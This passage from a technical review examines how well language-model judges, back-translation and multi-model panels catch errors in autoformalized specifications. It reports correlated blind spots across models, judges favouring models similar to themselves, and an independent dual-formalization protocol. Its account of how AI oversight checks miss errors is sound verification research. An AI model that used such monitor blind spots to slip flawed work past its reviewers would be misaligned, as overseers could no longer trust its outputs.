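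Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a step in which they translate the description back into formal language and use a solver to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. By a separate automatic measure, meaning had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the solver's check as in rules that passed. A failure is therefore a useful warning, but Amrollahi and colleagues point out that both formal versions can have the same wrong meaning and still pass.

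This process would not catch the error in the valve's closing time. The formal statement that the valve closes within 1 minute can be translated into English and back without loss, so the solver finds the two versions equivalent. Someone still has to compare the English sentence with the manual, and a language model that reads the wrong line again will accept the sentence.

A back-translation can also be better than the formal statement. Machine translation researchers have long known that a bad translation can produce a perfect back-translation, and *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of operator manuals for farm machinery, cites the idiom "tit for tat" as an early example. Suppose the weak condition from the first section, which checks only that the result is zero or more, is named "isMaximum". A language model that relies on the name may describe the condition as "the result is the largest number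 in the list", which matches the requirement exactly.

Ordinary language can also be too vague to reveal the error. "Every request is eventually acknowledged" may mean that each request gets its own acknowledgment, but the temporal-logic formula in the first section also allows one acknowledgment to cover 100 requests. Anyone who translates that formula back into natural English will probably write the original sentence again.

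For these reasons, a perfect score is hard to interpret. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine passed a round-trip check like the one Amrollahi and colleagues use. All 64 translations may well be right, but a misreading that came through the round trip unchanged would also pass. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) discusses Herald, a system that translates mathematics into Lean, whose developers had measured its accuracy with back-translation and a language-model judge. A manual check found that 67 percent of the translations were right, far from the judge's figure.

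### How often judges accept a wrong statement

False-acceptance rates vary widely between studies. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) altered mathematical statements, for example by dropping a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". Their language-model judge detected 63.3 percent of the altered statements.

| Study | Checker | Faulty statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
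| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex, reviewing its own specifications | 26% (49 of 191) |
| Mohammad and Sheikh | Language-model judge, Lean | 37% |
| Amster and colleagues | Direct comparison with hints, Lean | 4% |
| Amster and colleagues | Back-translation, Lean | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together, Lean | 2 of 6 |

The studies used different statements and different kinds of error, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones language models make. For example, a negated theorem is easier to notice than the unusual definition of a matrix inverse.

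The last row comes from a test of Aristotle, another mathematics system. Human reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 statements that both judges accepted, or 96 percent. But a majority of the reviewers found only six of Aristotle's compiled statements wrong, and the judges accepted two of those, including one on which the reviewers disagreed. Six cases are too few to estimate how often the judges miss errors, but they show that most approvals can be right even when a judge misses many of the errors.

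### Outside tools and newer language models

Checking improves when the feedback includes information from outside the formal text. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 look up definitions in Lean's library as well as read error messages, the number of statements that compiled but failed the check on meaning fell from 76 to 57. A lookup can reveal, for example, that Lean treats a missing inverse as zero. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a loop that also uses tests with known answers. When a program passed verification but its specification accepted a wrong test result, the loop sent that failure back to the language model, which tried again.

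Mohammad and Sheikh use Lean to test whether a formal statement matches the requirement. A language model lists claims that should follow from the requirement and claims that should not, and Lean tries to prove each one from the formal statement. The method flagged 89.6 percent of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the faithful ones. This is a large improvement over their judge, but they designed the tests to find the same types of alteration that they planted in the benchmark. The tests also come from a language model's reading of the requirement, so a misreading can affect both the statement and the tests.

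Trained detectors help too. Tan and colleagues trained one on the internal activity of the language model that gave the answer, then added a second detector that used a different language model. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding the second detector raised the success rate at telling wrong answers from right ones from 73 to 83 percent. How much a second detector helps depends on how often different language models make the same mistakes.

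The newest language models make far fewer translation errors. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced for the 227 textbook statements in a single attempt without tools, compared with 21 percent of its own. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 compiled statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected and classified only 4 as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by GPT-5.2.

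When fewer of a system's statements are unfaithful, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are correct. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the system's statements are unfaithful, 79 percent of the judge's rejections will be correct. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, 8 percent of the rejections will be correct, and people may start ignoring them.

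These results are encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues didn't have anyone review the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the new systems' full error rates remain unknown. The textbooks are also public, so the language models may have seen them in training. In a separate trial on 57 statements that people had judged unfaithful, the two reviewing language models missed about one in six.

Finding every error in a long text is harder than judging whether the whole is faithful. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave eight language models 460 mathematical statements with the definitions and context they depended on. The models had to match each phrase with its formal counterpart and mark every mismatch. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1 percent on judging whether a whole statement was faithful, but it found every defect in only 34.3 percent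 of the faulty statements, and in 4.5 percent of those with two or more defects.

A review loop that stops when the reviewer has no more complaints can leave defects in place. When a statement had two defects, GPT-6 Astra found exactly one of them 68 percent of the time. In such a loop, it would have correctly called the statement unfaithful, and the author would have repaired the defect it found, leaving the one it missed. Another review might catch that defect, but on average the language models missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three of their attempts.

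Feng and colleagues also withheld the context from some statements, so that nobody could tell whether the formal version was faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognised this in only 28.2 percent of cases. It usually supplied its own assumption and gave a definite verdict. For 52 of the 85 statements, it judged correctly when it had the context but gave a definite verdict every time the context was missing. If the valve's manual listed a closing time without stating whether it included the control unit's delay, a language model could fill in the missing assumption when writing the formal model and again when reviewing it, and the engineer would never learn that the manual was ambiguous.

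## Why different AI models make the same mistakes

If a language model misses many of its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have a different model review its work. Many engineers would choose one from another developer, hoping it makes different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often both models fail on the same case, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

### When two checkers miss the same error

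Let $x$ be an error in a formal model. Checker A misses it with probability $a(x)$, and checker B misses it with probability $b(x)$. If the checkers work separately, both miss this particular error with probability $a(x)b(x)$. Averaging over all the errors that a formalizer makes gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a\,b] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

$E[a]$ and $E[b]$ are the two average miss rates. The covariance is positive if B is more likely to miss the errors that A tends to miss, negative if B is less likely to miss them, and zero if A's weak points don't help predict B's.

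Suppose that half of a formalizer's errors are wrong numbers and half are omitted cases. Checker A misses 2 percent of the wrong numbers and 18 percent of the omissions, or 10 percent of all errors. Checker B also misses 10 percent of all errors. If B has the same miss rates as A for each kind of error, 1.64 percent of the errors get past both checkers. If B misses 10 percent of each kind, 1 percent get past both. If B is the reverse of A, missing 18 percent of the wrong numbers and 2 percent of the omissions, 0.36 percent get past both.

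This way of thinking comes from research on redundant software, in which engineers run several versions of a program in case one fails. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated each version as a random draw from the programs that programmers might write for the task. All versions then have the same function $a(x)$, and the covariance becomes the variance of $a$, which can't be negative. Programs written by people who never speak to each other will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

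*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. In that case $a$ and $b$ can differ, so their covariance can be zero or negative. Two checkers that work in very different ways could therefore, in principle, fail together less often than independent ones would.

### A blind spot that every checker shares

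Suppose a formalizer gets 10 percent of clauses wrong, and each checker misses 10 percent of errors. If three checkers miss errors independently, 0.01 percent of clauses will be wrong and still pass all three.

Now suppose that 8 percent of the errors are invisible to every checker, and that each checker independently misses about 2.2 percent of the rest. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, so someone who tests one checker at a time will see no difference. The results with several checkers are very different:

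| Number of checkers | Wrong clauses accepted, independent checkers | Wrong clauses accepted, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.804% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.800% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.800% |

With three checkers, the shared blind spot leaves about 80 times as many errors as there would be without it. In a formal model with 10,000 clauses, that means about 80 wrong clauses instead of one, and a fourth checker would find almost none of them.

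A blind spot can come from a reference document as well as from how developers train language models. If the valve manual for the water tank is out of date, every checker that compares the formal model with the manual will approve the wrong closing time.

### Why more checks stop helping

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, calculates how much a series of independent checks can improve the odds that a clause is right. In the example above, right clauses initially outnumber wrong ones by 9 to 1. Each independent check lets through only a tenth of the wrong clauses, so if the checkers never reject a right clause, each check multiplies the odds by 10. After three checks the odds are 9,000 to 1, and enough further checks can raise them to any level.

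Aksu left partly correlated checks as an open problem, and Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proposed a theory of them a month later. Han gives every error its own probability $\alpha$ of getting past a check. An error with a given $\alpha$ gets past $k$ checks with probability $\alpha^k$, so

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ checks} = \frac{\text{odds before}}{E[\alpha^k]}$$

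If a share $w$ of the errors has $\alpha = 1$, the denominator can't fall below $w$, so no number of checks can multiply the odds by more than $1/w$. With a blind spot of 8 percent, the limit is 12.5. A single check already multiplies the odds by 10, so all later checks together can add at most a factor of 1.25.

Later checks catch a smaller share of the errors that reach them, even if no error is completely undetectable, because the errors that get past earlier checks tend to be harder to detect. In Han's example, half of the answers are right, each check misses 30 percent of errors on average, and the results of any two checks on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. By Han's formula, the second check misses 51 percent of the errors that got past the first, and the third misses 62 percent of those that got past both. After five checks, 4.7 percent of the accepted answers are wrong,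 about 20 times the share expected if the checks were independent. After ten, 1.8 percent are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected under independence.

Too many checks can do harm if the checkers also reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 50 percent to 79 percent after five checks, then falls to 62 percent after twenty. By then the checks have rejected most of the right answers, while the wrong answers that are hardest to detect still pass.

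Han has so far tested the theory only on synthetic data. The theory also treats all checks as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one language model better than a group of models from several developers.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated verifiers whose blind spots were independent by design. Using four of them and accepting an answer only if all four passed it cut the blind-spot rate from 76 to 40 percent. Whether language models from different developers have blind spots that are close to independent would have to be measured.

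### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The founding experiment on this question used human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run in parallel, and the system takes the majority answer. The method assumes that programs developed independently will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

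*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines 27 versions of a program that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but the number of inputs on which more than one failed was substantially higher than would be expected if the versions had failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of misdescribing it.

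Later experiments also found that versions tend to fail together. Several versions together were still considerably more reliable than one, but far less reliable than if they had failed independently. The programmers had worked separately, so copying can't explain the result. Language models from rival companies may have more in common than those programmers did, because they learn from much of the same public text.

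N-version programming was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical work. Language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the technique again.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33 percent. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

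Chance is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting. Two students who had never met would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time, so some of the agreement between models comes from the questions. Manuals and specifications contain tempting wrong readings too, so a second language model can still make the same mistakes as the first.

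Kim and colleagues also estimated how much various shared features add to the agreement. The table combines some of their estimates.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Average language models from different developers | 40% | 60% |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 7 points | 2 points |
| Increase if the architecture is the same | 8 points | not estimated |
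| Increase if both are more accurate than average by one standard deviation | 5 points | 13 points |

On Hugging Face, a shared developer and a shared architecture each add a little more to the agreement between models than high accuracy does. On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer. But on both leaderboards, most of the agreement above chance, about 27 points, is present even between two average language models from different developers, so choosing another developer does not reduce that part.

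### Judges that favour similar language models

A raw agreement rate can mislead, because two accurate language models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

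Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the two language models assign to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated language models with the same accuracies. Suppose two language models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they agree 75 percent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

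Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge free-text answers from other models, without access to the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent, against 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B).

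Language models used as judges prefer models similar to themselves, partly because those models tend to be more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Judges also preferred similar models from other families, so barring them from scoring models from their own family would not remove the preference.

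They also compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to reverse it. Errors in the answer keys might explain some of it, because when a key is wrong, two very accurate models will both choose the true answer and be marked wrong.

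### Same family or different family

Three papers from 2026 compare how strongly errors correlate within and across model families.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Of the tasks in these studies, this is probably the closest to checking a formal statement against a requirement.

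Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared model families among 15 language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 open-weight language models and compared families with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

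| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Using models from different families reduces shared mistakes, but not by much. Kohli's same-family figure comes from only two pairs, and the three most correlated pairs in the study each combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) tested small language models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between same-family pairs and others.

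Suppose two checkers each miss a share $p$ of errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. By the covariance formula, the second checker misses a share $p + \rho(1-p)$ of the errors the first one missed. If $p$ is 10 percent, that share is about 50 percent using Kohli's correlation for models from the same family, and about 45 percent using the one for models from different families. For independent checkers, it would be 10 percent. Kohli's correlations cover every kind of wrong verdict, including false alarms, so these percentages are only a rough guide to missed errors.

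A second checker's accuracy can easily matter more than its model family. Suppose the first checker misses 20 percent of errors. A second checker from the same family that also misses 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.36 between the two checkers' misses, would leave 9.8 percent of errors undetected by both. A checker from a different family, with a correlation of 0.26, would leave the same share undetected if it missed 26 percent on its own.

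Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, switching to a model from a different family reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, partly because two of the families each contained only one language model, which was less accurate. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so testing particular pairs is much more useful than choosing models by family.

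### When the whole panel is wrong

Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth about as much as those of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. For Kohli's panel, $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent under independence. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

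Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the errors may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when language models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, but a vote couldn't show which one.

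Chen points out that pairwise correlations, however carefully measured, can't show how often every checker on a panel misses the same error. For example, three checkers might each miss half of all errors. In one case, all three catch the same quarter of the errors, and each pair misses a different quarter, which the third checker catches. In another case, all three miss the same quarter, and each checker alone misses a different quarter. Any two checkers look independent in both cases, but the three together catch every error in the first case and miss 25 percent in the second.

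The only way to learn how often every model fails on the same problem is to count those cases. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models, including GPT-5.5, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical method predicted 2.3 percent from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even 3 percent is above the prediction.

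Whether every language model missed the same question depended heavily on the question's format. On a multiple-choice science test, Chen found no question among 130 that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed the same 10 of 79 questions. With options, at least one model in a large panel will probably guess right. A formalizer writing a clause has no list of options, so the written version is the better comparison.

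### Why one study found little overlap

Tan and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this. They studied errors that a language model repeats every time it answers a given question, and found that different models rarely share them.

Part of the explanation is that the studies count different things. Suppose two language models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 20 of the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those. Kim and colleagues would report that the models agree 60 percent of the time when both err. Someone who asks how many of the first model's errors the second repeats would report 12 percent, which is also correct.

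Multiple-choice questions also make identical mistakes more likely, because there are only a few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, which have many possible wrong answers. They also tested fairly old language models, and both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that errors become more alike as accuracy rises. The result from Tan and colleagues may therefore be less true of current language models, though none of these studies repeated the test on the newest ones.

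Which result matters more depends on what the second language model does. If it writes its own version of a clause and someone compares the two, different mistakes will show up as a disagreement. The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found is encouraging for that method. But a model that reviews a finished clause can miss an error it would not have made itself. The relevant measure for review is the share of errors that both models miss, and the evidence on that from Kohli and from Gorbett and colleagues is more discouraging.

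Even those figures may be too optimistic for reviews of a formal model. In both studies, the language models judged fixed texts separately, but Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one language model judges what another has written.

### Measuring the blind spot

None of these studies measured shared blind spots on formal specifications, so a team that relies on several checkers has to measure the blind spots its checkers share. Han recommends testing the checkers on the formalizer's real errors, because a checker can be good at spotting errors in general and still miss the ones that formalizer tends to make.

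Running each checker twice on the same errors is enough to estimate the correlation between its verdicts, but the ceiling is much harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error were hardly enough to distinguish errors that a checker always misses from errors it misses 97 percent of the time. It took 50. The difference matters because enough repetitions would eventually catch an error that is missed 97 percent of the time.

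The simplest test of a panel of different checkers is to count the errors that all of them miss. Suppose people have found 100 errors in a formalizer's past work, and three checkers from different developers all miss the same 8. The best estimate of the panel's joint miss rate is then 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.5 to 15 percent. This estimate covers only the kinds of error that people found, so it leaves out errors that both the people and the checkers missed.

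## Writing the same formal model several times, independently

A second language model can write its own version of a clause from the source alone, instead of reviewing a finished one. If two versions written separately differ, that is a reason to check them both.

### Comparing two versions

First, someone splits the source into individual requirements and fixes the names that every formalizer must use, such as "level" for the water level in litres. The formalizers need shared names because a solver can't compare statements about unrelated variables. Each formalizer gets the same source and names, but doesn't see the others' work or the system that the formal model will help to check.

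A solver then compares the finished versions. Let $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ be two versions of a requirement, and let $C$ be the background facts that both take for granted, such as that the water level is never negative. The solver looks for a situation that satisfies either of these:

$$C \wedge \varphi_1 \wedge \neg\varphi_2 \qquad\qquad C \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \neg\varphi_1$$

If there is no situation that one version allows and the other forbids, the versions are logically equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns such a situation, and a person decides which version is right about it.

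Suppose one formalizer writes that the tank's valve closes within 1 minute and the other writes that it closes within 3 minutes. The solver might return a case where the valve is still open 2 minutes after the order to close. The engineer only has to find out whether that can happen, which is far easier than judging a whole formal model.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* applies this to a dialysis machine, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalizing each requirement five times. One requirement is that a fluid must stay between 33 and 40 °C. One version excludes both limits, another includes both, and a third includes only the upper one. The solver returns exactly 33 and exactly 40 °C as the temperatures where the versions differ. Of the machine's 64 requirements, 12 produced more than one version.

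In that system, the language model rewrites a disputed requirement until all five versions agree, and a person reviews the result. The versions came to agree for all 12 requirements, but this shows only that the new wording is clear. The language model may have chosen the wrong limit and stated it clearly. In *ClarifySTL* (2026), a language model turns the differences into questions and the user answers them, which seems safer.

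Correct formalizations of one sentence can differ in their names, structure and level of abstraction (*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, 2025), so comparing the wording of two versions would raise too many false alarms. Comparing only the final verdicts would miss real differences. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies formalizations that lead to the same verdict without being equivalent. For example, if the tank's controller orders the valve shut at 60 litres, the tank is safe whether the valve takes 1 minute or 3 to close. Both versions pass, so comparing verdicts wouldn't reveal the difference until someone raised the threshold to 75.

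The comparison also has to keep each formalization's assumptions separate. An early version of the Formal Context Protocol pooled both formalizers' assumptions before comparing their work. One formalizer had assumed that nobody adds items to a full queue. Applying that assumption to both formalizations hid their differences on full queues, so the protocol falsely certified four requirements. Shashank then changed it to compare each property under its own formalizer's assumptions, which removed all four false certifications.

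### What can differ between formalizers

Two formalizers can be independent in some respects and not in others. The table lists the main choices.

| What differs | Errors that a comparison can then expose | Errors that can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance (same language model, run again) | Slips that vary from run to run | Misreadings that the language model repeats every time |
| Prompt | Errors caused by one prompt's wording or examples | The language model's own habits |
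| Language model | Errors peculiar to one language model | Errors from the developer's data and methods |
| Developer | Errors from one developer's data and methods | Misreadings common to most language models |
| Formal language | Traps in one notation, such as Lean's value of zero for a missing inverse | A misunderstanding of the requirement itself |
| Human or AI author | Misreadings common to language models | Phrases that mislead people too |
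| Source document | Mistakes in one document | Mistakes that one document copied from the other |

Running the same language model again takes the least work, but it can fail badly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program has to return the last position at which a number in a list is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications. The most common version, with 8 votes, accepts −1 even when such a position exists. The correct version got 5 votes, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

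Dai and colleagues had the language model write each specification in two formal languages. A program builds both languages for the task from pieces of the language model's first attempts. It chooses the pieces so that none of those attempts has the same structure in both languages. This prevents the language model from writing the same formula twice with different symbols. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

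Writing the specifications in two different languages reduced shared errors, though not by much. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2 percent of the time on one set of programming problems and 10.1 percent on a harder set. When the two were in different languages, the rates were 21.9 and 5.7 percent.

The specifications that the system accepted were correct more often than those accepted by ordinary voting, but it accepted few. On the harder set, 50 percent of the specifications it accepted from GPT-5.4 mini passed the correctness tests, compared with 28 percent for voting. Averaged over all the language models tested, the system accepted a specification for only 9 percent of the harder problems, while voting accepted one for 49 percent. The first attempts included a correct specification for only 13 percent of those problems,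 so voting must often have accepted a wrong one.

Changing the language also exposed an ambiguity in one problem. The task was to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the problem description didn't cover empty words. In one of the formal languages, 8 of 10 specifications required the answer "false" for an empty word. In the other, all 10 required "true". Repetition in either language alone would have shown strong agreement and hidden the ambiguity.

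A conventional program can write the second version instead of a language model. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), a grammar of English written as a computer program derives the possible logical readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the language model's translation is equivalent to at least one of them. The grammar shares no training data with the language model, so it probably makes very different mistakes. But a translation can pass by matching a reading the writer didn't intend, and the check can't detect a wrong number in the original sentence.

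In all of these experiments, every formalizer worked from the same text. None tested giving the formalizers different documents, although that is the only choice in the table that can expose a mistake in the source.

### The Formal Context Protocol on hardware

Shashank tested the whole procedure in November 2026. In the Formal Context Protocol, a language model splits a request into requirements and flags ambiguous phrases. Two formalizers, working in isolation, then each write a formal version of the requirements. Software with no language model in it compares the versions and runs the proofs. It certifies a hardware requirement only if the proof succeeds and the two versions are equivalent, and it also screens for faults such as vacuous properties. Requirements it doesn't certify go to a person, with a concrete example if the software can find one.

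The hardware study covered four designs: a queue, an arbiter that decides which component may use a shared resource, a bridge between two communication interfaces, and a hub that builds on the bridge. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5, given different instructions about style, formalized each specification. Shashank scored their work against a reference version of every requirement and planted 28 faults in correct designs to see which checks would miss them.

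Of the 98 formalizations, 44 matched the reference. The others differed mostly in timing, conditions and how they resolved conflicts in the specification. If engineers had accepted every requirement for which the formalizer's own version was proved, they would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23 percent), while the protocol certified none.

Shashank also deliberately introduced faults into the reference versions, for example by dropping a condition or adding an assumption that hid a case. The protocol flagged all 161 faults, including 71 that would have led to a faulty design being certified.

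The two formalizers disagreed on 45 requirements, and every disagreement involved a real error. This is less impressive than it looks, because if only one meaning counts as right, two versions with different meanings can't both be right. But it does show that the comparison wasn't flagging harmless differences. If it had been, people would soon have learned to ignore it.

The cases of agreement are more informative. The formalizers agreed on 11 requirements and were wrong about 2. Both formalizers had read a sentence about taking turns as "shift the priority by one position", but the intended rule was a true rotation among the waiting components. Neither mistake led to a false certificate, because the wrong properties failed on the correct design and the protocol had already flagged the sentence as ambiguous. With only 11 cases, the true error rate among agreed requirements could be from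 about 2 to 52 percent.

### The price of certifying nothing falsely

A checker can avoid false certificates by certifying nothing, so the result must also be judged by how much the protocol accepted. Shashank compared five acceptance rules on correct and faulty designs.

| Rule for accepting a requirement without review | Accepted on correct designs | Violations certified on faulty designs |
|---|---|---|
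| The formalizer's own version is proved | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| Both versions are proved, with no comparison | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| The versions are equivalent given a minimal set of other requirements, which are proved | 64 of 104 | 5 of 244 |
| The versions are equivalent given all the other requirements, which are proved under both versions | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
| The versions are equivalent in every situation | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

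Requiring equivalence in every situation is too strict because many differences arise only in situations that another requirement already rules out. Suppose two tank specifications differ on the alarm only when the level is above 100 litres. If a separate requirement limits the level to 100 litres, and the verifier has proved that the system meets it, the difference doesn't matter.

Using the other requirements in this way raised the number accepted from 7 to 31 without any false certificates. But the whole increase came from the bridge, the only design that satisfied every requirement under both versions. A long specification with even one unproved requirement would not benefit from this rule.

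Even on designs that Shashank knew to be correct, people would have had to review 73 of the 104 cases. Accepting 64 cases would have reduced that to 40, but it would also have let through five violations, and in four of them both formalizers were wrong. The zero isn't a guarantee either, because the 244 violations come from only four designs, many of them from the same planted faults. They are much weaker evidence than 244 unrelated cases would be.

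Shashank also tried the protocol on a request for an email announcing a product. The email needed a greeting and three sentences about features, each followed by a sentence about a benefit, in a body of fewer than seven sentences. If the greeting counts as part of the body, no email can comply. A language-model judge passed three AI-written emails on every point. Its output included a note that the greeting wasn't counted, but no warning that every email fails if it is. The protocol produced a question about this for the person who made the request.

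To check the emails, two language models separately labelled the sentences. Comparing their work exposed a disagreement on 1 of 189 labels. It did not expose 2 labels that contradict the reference labels, and that Shashank counts as wrong, because the models agreed on them.

### Three language models, one misreading

The code study produced the protocol's only false certificates. Shashank wrote ten programming requests, each with a planted conflict between two rules, and had three language models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, write code and tests for each. All 30 programs passed their own tests, but each broke at least one rule in its request, with 33 violations in total. The tests missed all 33, while the protocol wrongly certified 3.

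In nine of the ten tasks, all three language models resolved the conflict the same way, and in eight of those their programs gave the same answer in every case tested. A developer who compared the three programs would probably have concluded that the request was clear.

All three false certificates came from the gift card whose $500 cap may or may not include the $5 bonus. All three language models that wrote the code counted the bonus toward the cap, so their programs refused some loads that the literal rule allows. Both formalizers read the cap the same way. The protocol had flagged the phrase as ambiguous in the requirement about the cap and left that requirement open. But whether the bonus counts also affects a separate requirement about when the program must accept a load. The protocol didn't flag that requirement and certified it for all three programs.

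Shashank extended the check from about 66,000 test calls to proofs that go beyond them, but this didn't help. The programs still satisfied every requirement as the two formalizers had written it.

To fix this, Shashank added another isolated language model as a formalizer, gave it the flagged phrase, and told it to use the reading that none of the others had chosen. If its version of a requirement differed from the others, that requirement depended on how the phrase was read, so it went to the person who wrote the request. This removed all three false certificates.

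Doing the same for every flagged phrase in the ten tasks took 20 more formalizers and cost $25. This rule also held back 12 of the 87 correct certificates, because a version with extra assumptions can differ from the others on nearly everything. A more selective rule held back only 3. Shashank wrote both rules after seeing the failure and tested them on the same ten tasks, so their performance on new requests is unknown.

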